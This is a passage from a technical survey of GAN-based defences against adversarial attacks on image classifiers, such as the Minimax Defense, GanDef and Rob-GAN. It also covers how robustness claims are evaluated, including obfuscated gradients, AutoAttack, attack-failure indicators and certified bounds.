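Earlier GANs also gave their discriminators class labels, usually to improve the generated images or to learn from fewer labelled ones. AC-GAN's discriminator, for example, has one output for whether an image is real or generated and a separate one for its class. Together they take only $K + 2$ numbers, but they don't show how the class probabilities depend on whether the image is real. In the invented example, the image is more likely an 8 if it is an original, and almost certainly a 3 if it is a redrawing. AC-GAN's outputs could give only the total probability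 of each digit and the total probabilities of an original and a redrawing.

### The loss and what the two networks compete over

Lindqvist and Izmailov give the loss for ten classes as

$$L = \sum_{i=0}^{9} \mathbb{E}_{x \mid y_i}[\log D(x)] + \sum_{i=10}^{19} \mathbb{E}_{x \mid y_i}[1 - \log D(G(x))].$$

The first sum covers original images and the second covers redrawn ones.

The second sum differs from the original GAN's $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$. Both expressions fall as $D(G(x))$ rises, so they push the discriminator in the same direction, but at $D(G(x)) = 0.01$ the original has a slope of about −1 and the new one a slope of −100. The discriminator would get its strongest push on redrawn images that it already recognises almost perfectly. The new expression may be a misprint. The formula also doesn't specify which of the 20 outputs $D$ stands for.

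AutoGAN's description is clearer. Its discriminator minimises categorical cross-entropy over all the labels. For an image of a 3, the loss is $-\log D_{\text{Real-3}}(x)$ on the original and $-\log D_{\text{Fake-3}}(G(x))$ on the redrawn version. If the generator follows the usual GAN pattern, it is trained to make the discriminator label the redrawn 3 as Real-3.

On this reading, the two networks compete over whether an image is "Real" or "Fake", but not over its class. Making a 3 look like an 8 does not help the generator, because it would lower the probability of Real-3. Unlike Wang and Yu's generator, this one does not search for errors that the classifier could then correct. Any resistance to attack must come from the redrawing, from the unusual way the discriminator learns, or from adversarial examples that the developer adds to the training set.

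Adding adversarial examples to the training data is optional. When Lindqvist and Izmailov added them, they used the same type of attack they later tested against and made new examples after every 60 batches. On CIFAR-10, 60 batches contain 7,680 images, so the examples were slightly out of date.

### The layers

All the generators shrink the image twice and then enlarge it again. Each shrinking step is a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in every 2-by-2 block. Each enlarging step repeats values to double the width and height. The convolutions use 3-by-3 filters, and a final sigmoid layer puts every pixel between 0 and 1. The weight counts below are calculated from the listed layers.

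| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in the image | 784 | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| Generator, filters per layer | 32, 32, 32, 32, 1 | 64, 64, 128, 128, 128, 64, 3 | 32, 32, 32, 32, 3 |
| Values after the second shrinking | 1,568 | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Generator weights | 28,000 | 483,000 | 30,000 |
| Discriminator, filters per layer | 32, 64 | 32, 32, 64, 64, 128, 64 | 32, 32, 64, 64, 128, 128 |
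| Discriminator, fully connected units before the output | 128 | None | 512 |
| Discriminator weights | Over 1 million | 234,000 | About 1.4 million |
| Discriminator's optimiser | Adadelta | RMSprop | SGD |
| Images per batch | 32 | 128 | 32 |
| Passes through the training set | 10 | 64 | 10 |

An autoencoder can remove noise by forcing the image through a representation too small to hold every detail. Only the traffic-sign generator does this, cutting 3,072 values to 2,048. At their narrowest point, the other two generators have a smaller grid than the image but so many channels that the representation holds at least twice as many values. These two could in principle pass a perturbation through unchanged, so anything they remove is a result of their training.

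The discriminators are ordinary small convolutional classifiers with twice the usual number of outputs. They shrink the image once for MNIST and three times for the colour datasets. All use dropout and batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network to a standard range. The layer table lists 20 outputs for the traffic-sign discriminator, but 43 classes would need 86, so the table above assumes 86.

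Every generator uses Adadelta. Training also involves an "adversarial model", which uses plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In GAN code written with Keras, the library Lindqvist and Izmailov used, this name normally means the generator joined to a discriminator with frozen weights, so that the discriminator's gradient can update the generator. The optimisers in the table come from the account of the experiments, but elsewhere Lindqvist and Izmailov write that all three discriminators use SGD.

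### A classifier that gradient descent would not find

Lindqvist and Izmailov offer two arguments for the design. One concerns the leading attacks, which all follow gradients. Lindqvist and Izmailov argue that such attacks rely on the classifier having learned by gradient descent on a loss of its own. A discriminator's loss also depends on a generator that keeps changing. Training may therefore take the discriminator to weights that ordinary gradient descent would never reach, where attacks built for ordinary classifiers may fail. For the claim about unreachable weights, they cite theoretical work by Constantinos Daskalakis and Ioannis Panageas on where gradient methods settle in minimax problems.

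The argument is most plausible for transfer attacks, because a network with very different weights might not share the mistakes that ordinary networks have in common. It is much weaker for white-box attacks, because the trained discriminator still has an input gradient. The method also differs less from gradient descent than it sounds, since the Minimax Defense trains two networks in turn using Adadelta, RMSprop and SGD, which are all forms of gradient descent.

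### Reshaping the data

The other argument is that the dataset is at fault. Very few of the possible arrangements of pixels look like a digit or a truck, and researchers often picture the realistic ones as a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all images. Adversarial examples transfer between neural networks and to decision trees, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which have little in common except their training data. Lindqvist and Izmailov conclude that gaps in the data are the cause. Every classifier's boundary shifts towards regions with few training images.

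Suppose each image is described by one number. Images of the digit 3 have values below 5, and images of the digit 7 have values above 5. The training set contains 3s with values up to 4 but no 7s with values below 8. A classifier that places its boundary midway between the two groups puts it at 6 instead of 5. It correctly classifies a new 7 at 6.2, but an attacker can change the answer by moving that image just over 0.2. With the boundary at 5, the attacker would have to move it just over 1.2. Any other classifier that uses the midpoint makes the same mistake, so the attack transfers to it.

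Earlier defences such as MagNet, Defense-GAN and APE-GAN try to move an altered image back onto the original manifold. If that manifold has gaps, moving the image back restores the problem. Lindqvist and Izmailov want the generator to create a different manifold on which the classes are easier to separate, and they expect the class labels in the discriminator to push the generator towards one. In the example, a generator that redrew every 3 near 2 and every 7 near 9 would leave plenty of room for the boundary.

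In the redrawn images, backgrounds are blurrier than in the originals and a bird loses its feather detail, while the outlines and numbers on traffic signs stand out more. One handwritten 3 loses the small turn at its top left.

But the generator learns from the same training images as the classifier, and these include no 7s from the gap. Given an altered image at 5.9, the generator may redraw it near 9 or near 2. The outcome depends on how well the generator handles images unlike those in its training set, which was also the ordinary classifier's problem.

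### Reported accuracies

For comparison, Lindqvist and Izmailov trained ordinary classifiers with the same layers as the discriminators but one output per class. They generated the attacks with CleverHans, a public library of attack code.

They ran CW at confidence settings of 0 and 40. The setting is how far the wrong class's logit must exceed every other logit. A setting of 40 makes the wrong class at least $e^{40}$, or about $2 \times 10^{17}$, times as probable as any other, and requires larger changes to the image than a setting of 0 does.

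Accuracy under attack (%), with the ordinary classifier's clean accuracy in brackets:

| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Minimax Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (98.93) | FGSM, 0.1 | 81.18 | 97.01 |
| | CW, confidence 40 | 0.79 | 97.50 |
| | CW, confidence 0 | 0.84 | 98.07 |
| | DeepFool | 1.12 | 98.87 |
| CIFAR-10 (83.14) | FGSM, 0.1 | 10.28 | 76.79 |
| | CW, confidence 40 | 8.82 | 69.73 |
| | CW, confidence 0 | 8.73 | 73.90 |
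| | DeepFool | 8.99 | 76.61 |
| Traffic signs (96.97) | FGSM, 0.1 | 28.74 | 81.41 |
| | CW, confidence 40 | 1.56 | 94.54 |
| | CW, confidence 0 | 1.41 | 93.66 |
| | DeepFool | 1.43 | 94.57 |

These results would be extraordinary if they were robust accuracies. Under DeepFool, the defended system's accuracy was within 0.1 points of the ordinary classifier's clean accuracy on MNIST and within 2.4 points on traffic signs. Assuming pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 is also about three times the 8/255 that most CIFAR-10 researchers use.

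Some of the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign results come from systems that were also adversarially trained on the attack being tested, so those figures do not measure the GAN design alone. The bracketed clean accuracies are for the ordinary classifiers. Lindqvist and Izmailov do not give the complete system's accuracy on unaltered images, so the loss of accuracy from redrawing them is unknown.

On MNIST and traffic signs, FGSM did the least damage to the ordinary classifier and the most to the defended system. This may be because redrawing an image can easily disturb the minimal changes that CW and DeepFool make, whereas FGSM makes the largest change its limit allows.

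In a separate comparison with MagNet on MNIST, the Minimax Defense was 98.52% accurate under FGSM at budgets of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, and 86.72% accurate at 0.3. The figure for 0.1 differs from the 97.01% in the main results, and Lindqvist and Izmailov do not explain why.

### Which part does the work?

Only the AutoGAN experiments test the generator without its discriminator. Trained without adversarial examples, AutoGAN reached up to 89% accuracy on 3s and 7s under FGSM, while an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 1%. Lindqvist and colleagues then kept the trained generator but replaced the discriminator with an ordinary two-label classifier trained on redrawn digits. Its accuracy was 50% at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, 1% at 0.3 and 3% at 0.4.

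Guessing between two classes would score about 50%, so an accuracy of 1% means that the attack still determined the classifier's answer after the generator redrew the images. The generator was therefore not cleaning the images in a way that any classifier could use. AutoGAN's pictures are consistent with this, since the generator left digits that had not been attacked as they were, but turned some attacked ones into shapes that do not look like digits.

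Lindqvist and colleagues concluded that both networks are necessary. They considered this a security advantage because they expected attackers to have access only to the discriminator. They therefore computed FGSM on the discriminator alone, which is not a white-box attack on the whole system.

### Extra labels without a generator

Lindqvist's later work dropped the generator but kept the idea of giving an image a second label and translating it back. In *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail*, Lindqvist (2020) trained a classifier on an extra copy of each image with a different, designated label. Because the copy is at zero distance from the original, an attack like CW should produce the designated label, from which the system can work out the true class. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (Lindqvist, 2021) presents this as a substitute for adversarial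 examples in training. The argument covers only attacks that minimise the perturbation, which excludes FGSM and PGD.

*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) combines adversarial training with a second label for each class, a dummy class that takes adversarial examples. At inference, the system converts a dummy prediction to the original class. The reported clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are both higher than those of earlier methods. Lindqvist's doctoral thesis, *Improving classifier robustness* (2025), uses symmetry to defend neural networks, and its four papers do not include the Minimax Defense.

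### A discriminator that looks for signs of an attack

A discriminator can also help train a separate classifier. In 2018, Matyasko and Chau treated the attack as the generator and trained a critic to tell ordinary images from adversarial ones. They wanted a classifier that an attacker could fool only with images that really look like the wrong class.

The discriminator of Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019), in *GanDef*, never sees an image. It reads the classifier's logits $z$ and predicts whether the image behind them was clean or perturbed, a fact denoted by $s$. The game is

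$$\min_C \max_D \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_C(z \mid x)\right] - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_D(s \mid z)\right].$$

The first term is the classifier's loss on a mix of clean and attacked images. The second is the discriminator's loss, which the classifier is trained to increase. Suppose half the images are perturbed. If the discriminator assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right answer each time, its loss is 0.11. If the logits contain no information about whether an image is perturbed, the best it can do is assign 0.5 each time, for a loss of 0.69. The classifier therefore takes the generator's role, producing logits instead of images, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight the discriminator's loss has in the classifier's training. Liu and colleagues showed that if both networks could represent any function, the ideal solution would be an accurate classifier whose logits do not depend on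 whether the image is perturbed.

The adversarial examples come from PGD rather than a trained network. The discriminator is updated several times for each update of the classifier. In early trials, clean accuracy fluctuated widely during training. Liu and colleagues fixed this by training the classifier only to make perturbed images look clean to the discriminator, because also requiring it to make clean images look perturbed was too strict.

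GanDef was compared with training on PGD examples alone, training on a mix of clean and PGD examples, and logit pairing, which penalises differences between the classifier's logits for the clean and attacked versions of an image.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 (%):

| Training method | Clean | FGSM | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.69 | 18.43 | 6.48 | 6.44 |
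| PGD only | 82.06 | 56.18 | 51.51 | 48.33 |
| Clean and PGD | 83.70 | 52.21 | 47.11 | 43.48 |
| Logit pairing | 84.21 | 51.63 | 46.53 | 43.28 |
| GanDef | 84.05 | 54.14 | 49.21 | 45.62 |
| GanDef-Comb | 63.97 | 87.61 | 80.39 | 73.56 |

With $\gamma = 0$, GanDef reduces to ordinary training on both clean and PGD examples, so comparing GanDef with that row shows what the discriminator adds. The discriminator raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by about two points without lowering it on clean images. Training on PGD examples alone still gave almost three points higher accuracy than GanDef under attack. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the discriminator did not help. GanDef was 93.62% accurate under 80-step PGD, compared with 93.99% for the clean-and-PGD mix and 95.42% for logit pairing.

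GanDef-Comb keeps the discriminator after training and uses it to flag adversarial images. An attacked image appears to count as handled correctly if the classifier labels it correctly or the discriminator flags it. The discriminator also wrongly flags many clean images, which explains the 20-point drop in accuracy on them. Liu and colleagues calculated that GanDef-Comb has the best overall accuracy once more than 41.7% of incoming images are adversarial, the point where it overtakes PGD-only training under 20-step PGD. But the attacks in this test target the classifier, and an attacker who knew about the discriminator would try to evade it too.

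### A discriminator that faces two opponents

*Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2018) began with a weakness of PGD training. On CIFAR-10, a PGD-trained network became robust around its training images but not elsewhere. The network was far more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images. During training, its input gradient stayed small on the training images but kept growing on the test images.

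More training images would help, so Liu and Hsieh used a GAN to supply them. As in AC-GAN, their generator makes a new image from random numbers and a class label. A PGD attack separately perturbs the real images before the discriminator sees them. The discriminator has two outputs, one for whether an image is real or generated and one for its class.

In AC-GAN, both networks are trained to make the class output correct on generated images. Liu and Hsieh saw a problem when the generator draws badly, because the discriminator then struggles to classify pictures that don't look like anything. They split the classification term into one part for real images and another for generated ones:

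$$L_{C_1} = \mathbb{E}[\log P(c \mid x_{\text{real}})], \qquad L_{C_2} = \mathbb{E}[\log P(c \mid x_{\text{fake}})].$$

$L_S$ measures how well the discriminator separates real from generated images. The discriminator maximises $L_S + L_{C_1}$ and the generator maximises $L_{C_2} - L_S$, so poor generated images affect only the discriminator's real-or-generated output.

After this joint training, a fine-tuning stage trains the discriminator only to predict class labels, using PGD-perturbed versions of both real and generated images. Liu and Hsieh found that this improved accuracy considerably.

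The published version, *Rob-GAN* (2019), compares the result with PGD training of the same network on CIFAR-10 and on 64-by-64-pixel images from 143 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The paper scales pixels from −1 to 1, so this report halves its budgets to match the 0-to-1 scale.

Accuracy under PGD (%):

| Dataset | Budget | PGD training | Rob-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 81.45 | 81.10 |
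| | 0.01 | 69.15 | 70.41 |
| | 0.02 | 53.74 | 57.43 |
| | 0.04 | 23.58 | 30.25 |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | 0 | 20.05 | 32.40 |
| | 0.005 | 18.30 | 25.20 |
| | 0.01 | 12.52 | 19.10 |
| | 0.015 | 8.32 | 13.70 |

On CIFAR-10, the two networks were almost equally accurate on clean images, so Rob-GAN's 6.7-point lead at the largest budget reflects better resistance to the attack. On ImageNet, Rob-GAN was 12 points more accurate on clean images, but both networks kept about 42% of their clean accuracy at the largest budget. The generated images seem to have improved the network's general recognition of photographs more than its resistance to attacks.

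Rob-GAN doesn't use its generator after training, so an attacker faces only an ordinary classifier. *Improving Global Adversarial Robustness Generalization* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2021) presents ATGAN, which also builds adversarial training into a GAN, but its generator takes an image as input, like the one in the Minimax Defense. Wang and colleagues added adversarial training to remove obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that they describe as common in earlier GAN-based defences.

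## What does accuracy under standard attacks establish?

Researchers usually evaluate a defence by running a few standard attacks and counting the images that the classifier still labels correctly. The result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack that fails on an image may have missed an adversarial example.

Suppose a researcher runs three attacks on ten images, all of which the classifier labels correctly when they are unaltered:

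| Attack | Images misclassified | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 70 |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60 |
| C | 1, 7 | 80 |
| Any of the three | 1 to 7 | 30 |

No single attack lowers accuracy below 60%. But an attacker needs only one success per image, and the classifier labels only images 8, 9 and 10 correctly under all three attacks, so robust accuracy is at most 30%. Attack C is the weakest of the three, but it lowers this bound from 40% to 30% because it is the only one that works on image 7.

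To write this as a formula, let $c$ be 1 if the classifier labels an image correctly and 0 if it does not, and let $a(x)$ be the version of image $x$ that attack $a$ produces. For $n$ images and a set $S$ of allowed perturbations,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{\delta \in S} c(x_i+\delta) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_a c(a(x_i)) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c(a(x_i)).$$

The left side is robust accuracy. In the example, the middle is 30% and the right side is 60%. Running more attacks can bring the middle closer to robust accuracy, but the researcher can't tell how large the remaining gap is.

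Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend reporting the middle quantity. This also avoids inconclusive comparisons in which each defence does better under a different attack. For example, the noise-fed classifier in *Robustness-via-Synthesis* beat PGD training under FGSM on CIFAR-10 but lost to it under CW.

Random testing cannot replace a deliberate search for faults. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate attacker might find it quickly.

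They also argue that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because researchers tuned those attacks to earlier defences. The evaluation needs adaptive attacks and should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a secret, such as a random number drawn afresh for each image, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Wang and Yu suggest keeping the training method secret, but this does not meet the standard, because replacing a leaked method would mean training a new classifier in a different way.

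### How a defence can hide its adversarial examples

Gradient masking is a common reason attacks miss adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design causes it. They described three kinds of "obfuscated gradients" and a way around each.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, either because part of the defence is not differentiable or because of numerical errors. For example, a defence might round each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.2 before passing the image to the linear classifier with weights $(1, -1)$. A tiny change to either pixel of the image $(0.6, 0.4)$ does not alter the rounded values, so the input gradient is zero. FGSM therefore leaves the image unchanged, and the defence appears to work. But adding $(-0.15, +0.15)$ gives $(0.45, 0.55)$, which rounds to $(0.4, 0.6)$. The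 score is then −0.2, so the classifier gets the image wrong, as it did without the defence.

Athalye and colleagues find such examples with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the defence normally in the forward pass but replaces the faulty part with a differentiable approximation when computing the gradient. Here the attacker can use an approximation that leaves the pixels unchanged in place of rounding. The gradient then has the signs $(-, +)$, and FGSM finds the adversarial example.

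Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly alter the image or the network each time they run. A gradient computed on one run may point the wrong way on the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

Very long computations, such as a defence that processes the image in a loop, can make gradients vanish or explode because the gradient is a product of many factors. Fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to about $10^{-15}$, and fifty factors of 2 to about $10^{15}$. The attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

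Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose developers had claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Four of the seven were CIFAR-10 defences with a budget of 0.031, and their accuracy fell to between 0% and 9%. PGD training, also among the nine, did not rely on obfuscated gradients and kept 47% accuracy.

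Gradient masking can also arise unintentionally during training. A likely example is Robey and colleagues' FGSM-trained network, which resisted FGSM but collapsed under PGD.

Even the scale of the logits can mask a gradient. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and the correct class's logit is 0.2 higher than the other. Multiplying both logits by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged but widens the gap to 200. The wrong class's probability is then about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost all of its input gradients were zero until Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant.

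### Warning signs

Some results are impossible if the attacks are working properly. Athalye and colleagues listed five, which Carlini and colleagues included in a longer checklist:

- One-step attacks do better than many-step attacks. A many-step attack can do everything a one-step attack can, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck or has a bug.
- Transfer attacks do better than white-box attacks. A white-box attacker could use the transferred examples too. Hamm and Mehra's classifier showed this sign after 80 rounds of retraining at a budget of 0.4, when digits from an old attack fooled it far more often than a new white-box attack did.
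- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. Such an attacker could replace the image with one from another class. Even a budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale is enough to turn every image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.
- Accuracy does not fall as the budget grows. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, and more, so significantly increasing it should produce more errors.
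- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Useful gradients should make the search easier.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of attack steps to check that accuracy stays the same. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, they expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, and they consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

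The absence of these signs proves little. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy their whole checklist, and that some of the strongest defences do not meet every item. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. They argued that the signs miss some cases of obfuscation, particularly in defences that add random noise to the network.

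Jiang and colleagues checked L2L, their method of training against a generator that takes the classifier's gradients as input, against both lists. More PGD steps and larger budgets lowered accuracy, transfer attacks were weaker than white-box ones, and PGD with a very large budget succeeded on every CIFAR-100 image. This is reasonable evidence that L2L does not rely on gradient masking. But they reported no such checks for the version that combines L2L with adversarial interpolation, which had the highest accuracies in their paper.

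### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that did not depend on how well a defence's developers tuned their attacks. They identified PGD's fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss as weaknesses.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with steps of twice the budget to explore widely. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it restarts from the best point found so far.

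They also proposed a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two classes have 4 and 1, the loss is $-(5-4)/(5-1) = -0.25$. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 still gives −0.25, so a defence can't hide its gradient by rescaling them. The loss is positive when the classifier is wrong.

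AutoAttack combines four attacks:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
3. A targeted version of FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes and observes the classifier's scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

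An image counts as robust only if it survives all four.

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In their main comparison of 49 classifiers without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining classifier, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from a PGD variant with 180 restarts, a test that takes far more computation.

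The retest covered adversarial interpolation, Jang and colleagues' L2L-DA, and feature scattering, which perturbs a batch of images to make the distribution of their features as different as possible from that of the clean batch.

Accuracy (%), with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST:

| Dataset and defence | Clean | Reported under attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
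|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10, L2L-DA | 78.91 | 37.40 | 37.76 | 34.96 | 35.50 | 44.33 | 34.95 |
| CIFAR-10, feature scattering | 89.98 | 60.6 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| MNIST, PGD training | 98.53 | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
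| MNIST, L2L-DA | 98.47 | 94.61 | 94.05 | 93.56 | 94.74 | 88.00 | 87.99 |

On CIFAR-10, L2L-DA's accuracy was 2.45 points lower under AutoAttack than in Jang and colleagues' own evaluation, so the two results were close. The drop for PGD training was slightly larger. On MNIST, L2L-DA had appeared five points more accurate than PGD training, but this advantage disappeared under AutoAttack. Square Attack found errors that the three gradient-based attacks had missed, which suggests some gradient masking.

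The results for feature scattering and adversarial interpolation changed far more. Their reported accuracies were well above that of PGD training, but in the retest both were more than seven points below it. Much of the overestimate came from using cross-entropy as the attack loss. For adversarial interpolation, APGD left an accuracy of 71.40% with cross-entropy, 49.40% with the untargeted DLR loss and 37.54% when it targeted each wrong class in turn. Square Attack also lowered accuracy more than APGD with cross-entropy did on both defences, which was a clear warning that the cross-entropy results overstated robustness.

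L2L's highest scores came from adding its generator to adversarial interpolation. Jiang and colleagues reported accuracies of 80.87% under 20-step PGD and 79.20% under 100-step PGD. The small difference suggests that the attack had converged, but an attack can converge to a poor solution. In the same tests, the accuracy of interpolation training without the generator fell by more than seven points under the longer attack. Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 36.45% for a similar network trained without the generator, so these PGD attacks can miss many adversarial examples. They did not test the combination with L2L, so its robust accuracy is unknown, but the reported 79% is not good evidence that it is high.

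Carlini and colleagues advise later authors to quote the corrected accuracy once someone has broken a defence, but this does not always happen. In 2021, a year after the retest, *Robustness-via-Synthesis* cited feature scattering and adversarial interpolation as ways to improve accuracy on clean images without sacrificing robustness.

Even AutoAttack can miss many errors. One defence in Croce and Hein's study, k-winners-take-all, makes the classifier's output jump as the pixels change. Its developers had reported 52.4% accuracy, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.50%. Square Attack with twice as many queries and ten restarts then lowered it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

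### Testing the attack

Another approach is to check whether an attack is strong enough to support a claim of robustness. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed six automatic checks, each with a suggested remedy:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The input gradient is zero or the computer cannot calculate it | Use BPDA |
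| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by an average of 10% or more at points very close to the image | Average over random changes |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later point that is not one | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more or larger steps |
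| Transfer failure | The example fools a substitute network but not the real system | Attack the whole system |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the attack's loss |

Pintor and colleagues found the silent success fault in the PGD code of four popular attack libraries, including CleverHans.

Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to seven defences with reported accuracies between 32% and 95%. After they fixed the attacks, no defence was more than 9% accurate on their samples of 100 images. One defence compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Its developers could not differentiate through the compression, so they ran DeepFool on the undefended network and tested the resulting images on the defended one. DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, so its examples transfer poorly, and the defence appeared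 74% accurate. When Pintor and colleagues attacked the whole system using PGD with an approximate gradient for the compression, accuracy fell to 1%.

The checks can miss faults in an evaluation, and a failed check doesn't prove that the reported accuracy is too high. Pintor and colleagues compare the checks to software tests, which can find known faults but can't prove that a program has none. They also ran two versions of APGD on six more recent defences, most of them from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. For every defence, unconstrained attacks failed on at least two of the ten images they checked. They concluded that the reported accuracies might be unreliable, but did not show that better attacks would lower them.

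Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack on a problem that they know it can solve. They compare a claim of robustness to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A reader who finds an error in the proof has good reason to doubt the theorem, even without a counterexample. Their "binarisation test" works as follows:

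1. Choose a test image, then generate random versions of it well inside the budget and others exactly at its limit.
2. Run all these images through the defended network and record the values in its last hidden layer.
3. Train a new final layer to put the inner points in one class and the outer points in another. Skip the image if the new layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the unaltered image.

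The unaltered image belongs to the inner class, so every outer point is an adversarial example within the budget. An attack that finds none is too weak to show that the original network is robust. The researchers also run a random attack with about the same number of tries. If it succeeds nearly as often as the attack being tested, the test is too easy.

The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed a test that requires success on at least 95% of images. For one of these defences, with a reported accuracy of 60.15%, the attack succeeded on only 4% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues traced the failure to batch normalisation, whose statistics kept changing while the attack ran. After they froze the statistics and increased the PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test and cut the defence's accuracy to 1% or less.

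Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One aimed a working attack away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, so the attack sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test can't detect this error because its new classifier always labels the starting image correctly. The other evaluated feature scattering, where random guessing solved more than 75% of the test problems.

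The original attack on adversarial interpolation failed, and so did the stronger attack that Zimmermann and colleagues took from AutoAttack's collection. The defence's robust accuracy may therefore be even lower than 36.45%.

Data privacy researchers have run into the same problem. In a model inversion attack, the attacker uses a trained network to reconstruct recognisable training images, such as people's faces. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that developers often tested defences with one fixed attack. Changing the attack's loss and multiplying its learning rate by ten raised its success rate against one defence from 10.5% to 69.2%.

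The attack's measured success also depended on which separate classifier judged whether each reconstruction showed the right person. For one adversarially trained network, an ordinary scoring classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructed faces, while an adversarially trained one recognised 90.1% of the same images. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one scoring classifier as well as adaptive attacks.

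### What a proof adds

Certified robustness gives a lower bound, because the researcher proves that no adversarial example exists within the budget rather than searching for one. In the two-pixel example, an attack with budget $\varepsilon$ can lower the score of 0.2 by at most $2\varepsilon$, so no attack, known or unknown, can change the answer with a budget below 0.1.

Deep networks are harder to certify. One method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values each pixel may take and calculates a range for every value in each successive layer, up to the logits. If the correct class's lowest possible logit is above every other class's highest, the method certifies the image. But the ranges are often wider than necessary. For example, if a network subtracts a number between 0 and 1 from itself, the answer is always 0, but the method calculates a range of −1 to 1. This extra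 width builds up from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify an image that is robust.

A lower bound is most informative alongside a strong attack. The most robust MNIST classifier in Croce and Hein's retest had been trained to be certifiable. Its reported accuracy under attack was 96.38%, which AutoAttack lowered to 93.96%. The certified lower bound was 93.32%, so the true robust accuracy on the test set lies within a range of 0.64 points. The accuracies quoted so far for classifiers trained against generators have no such lower bound.

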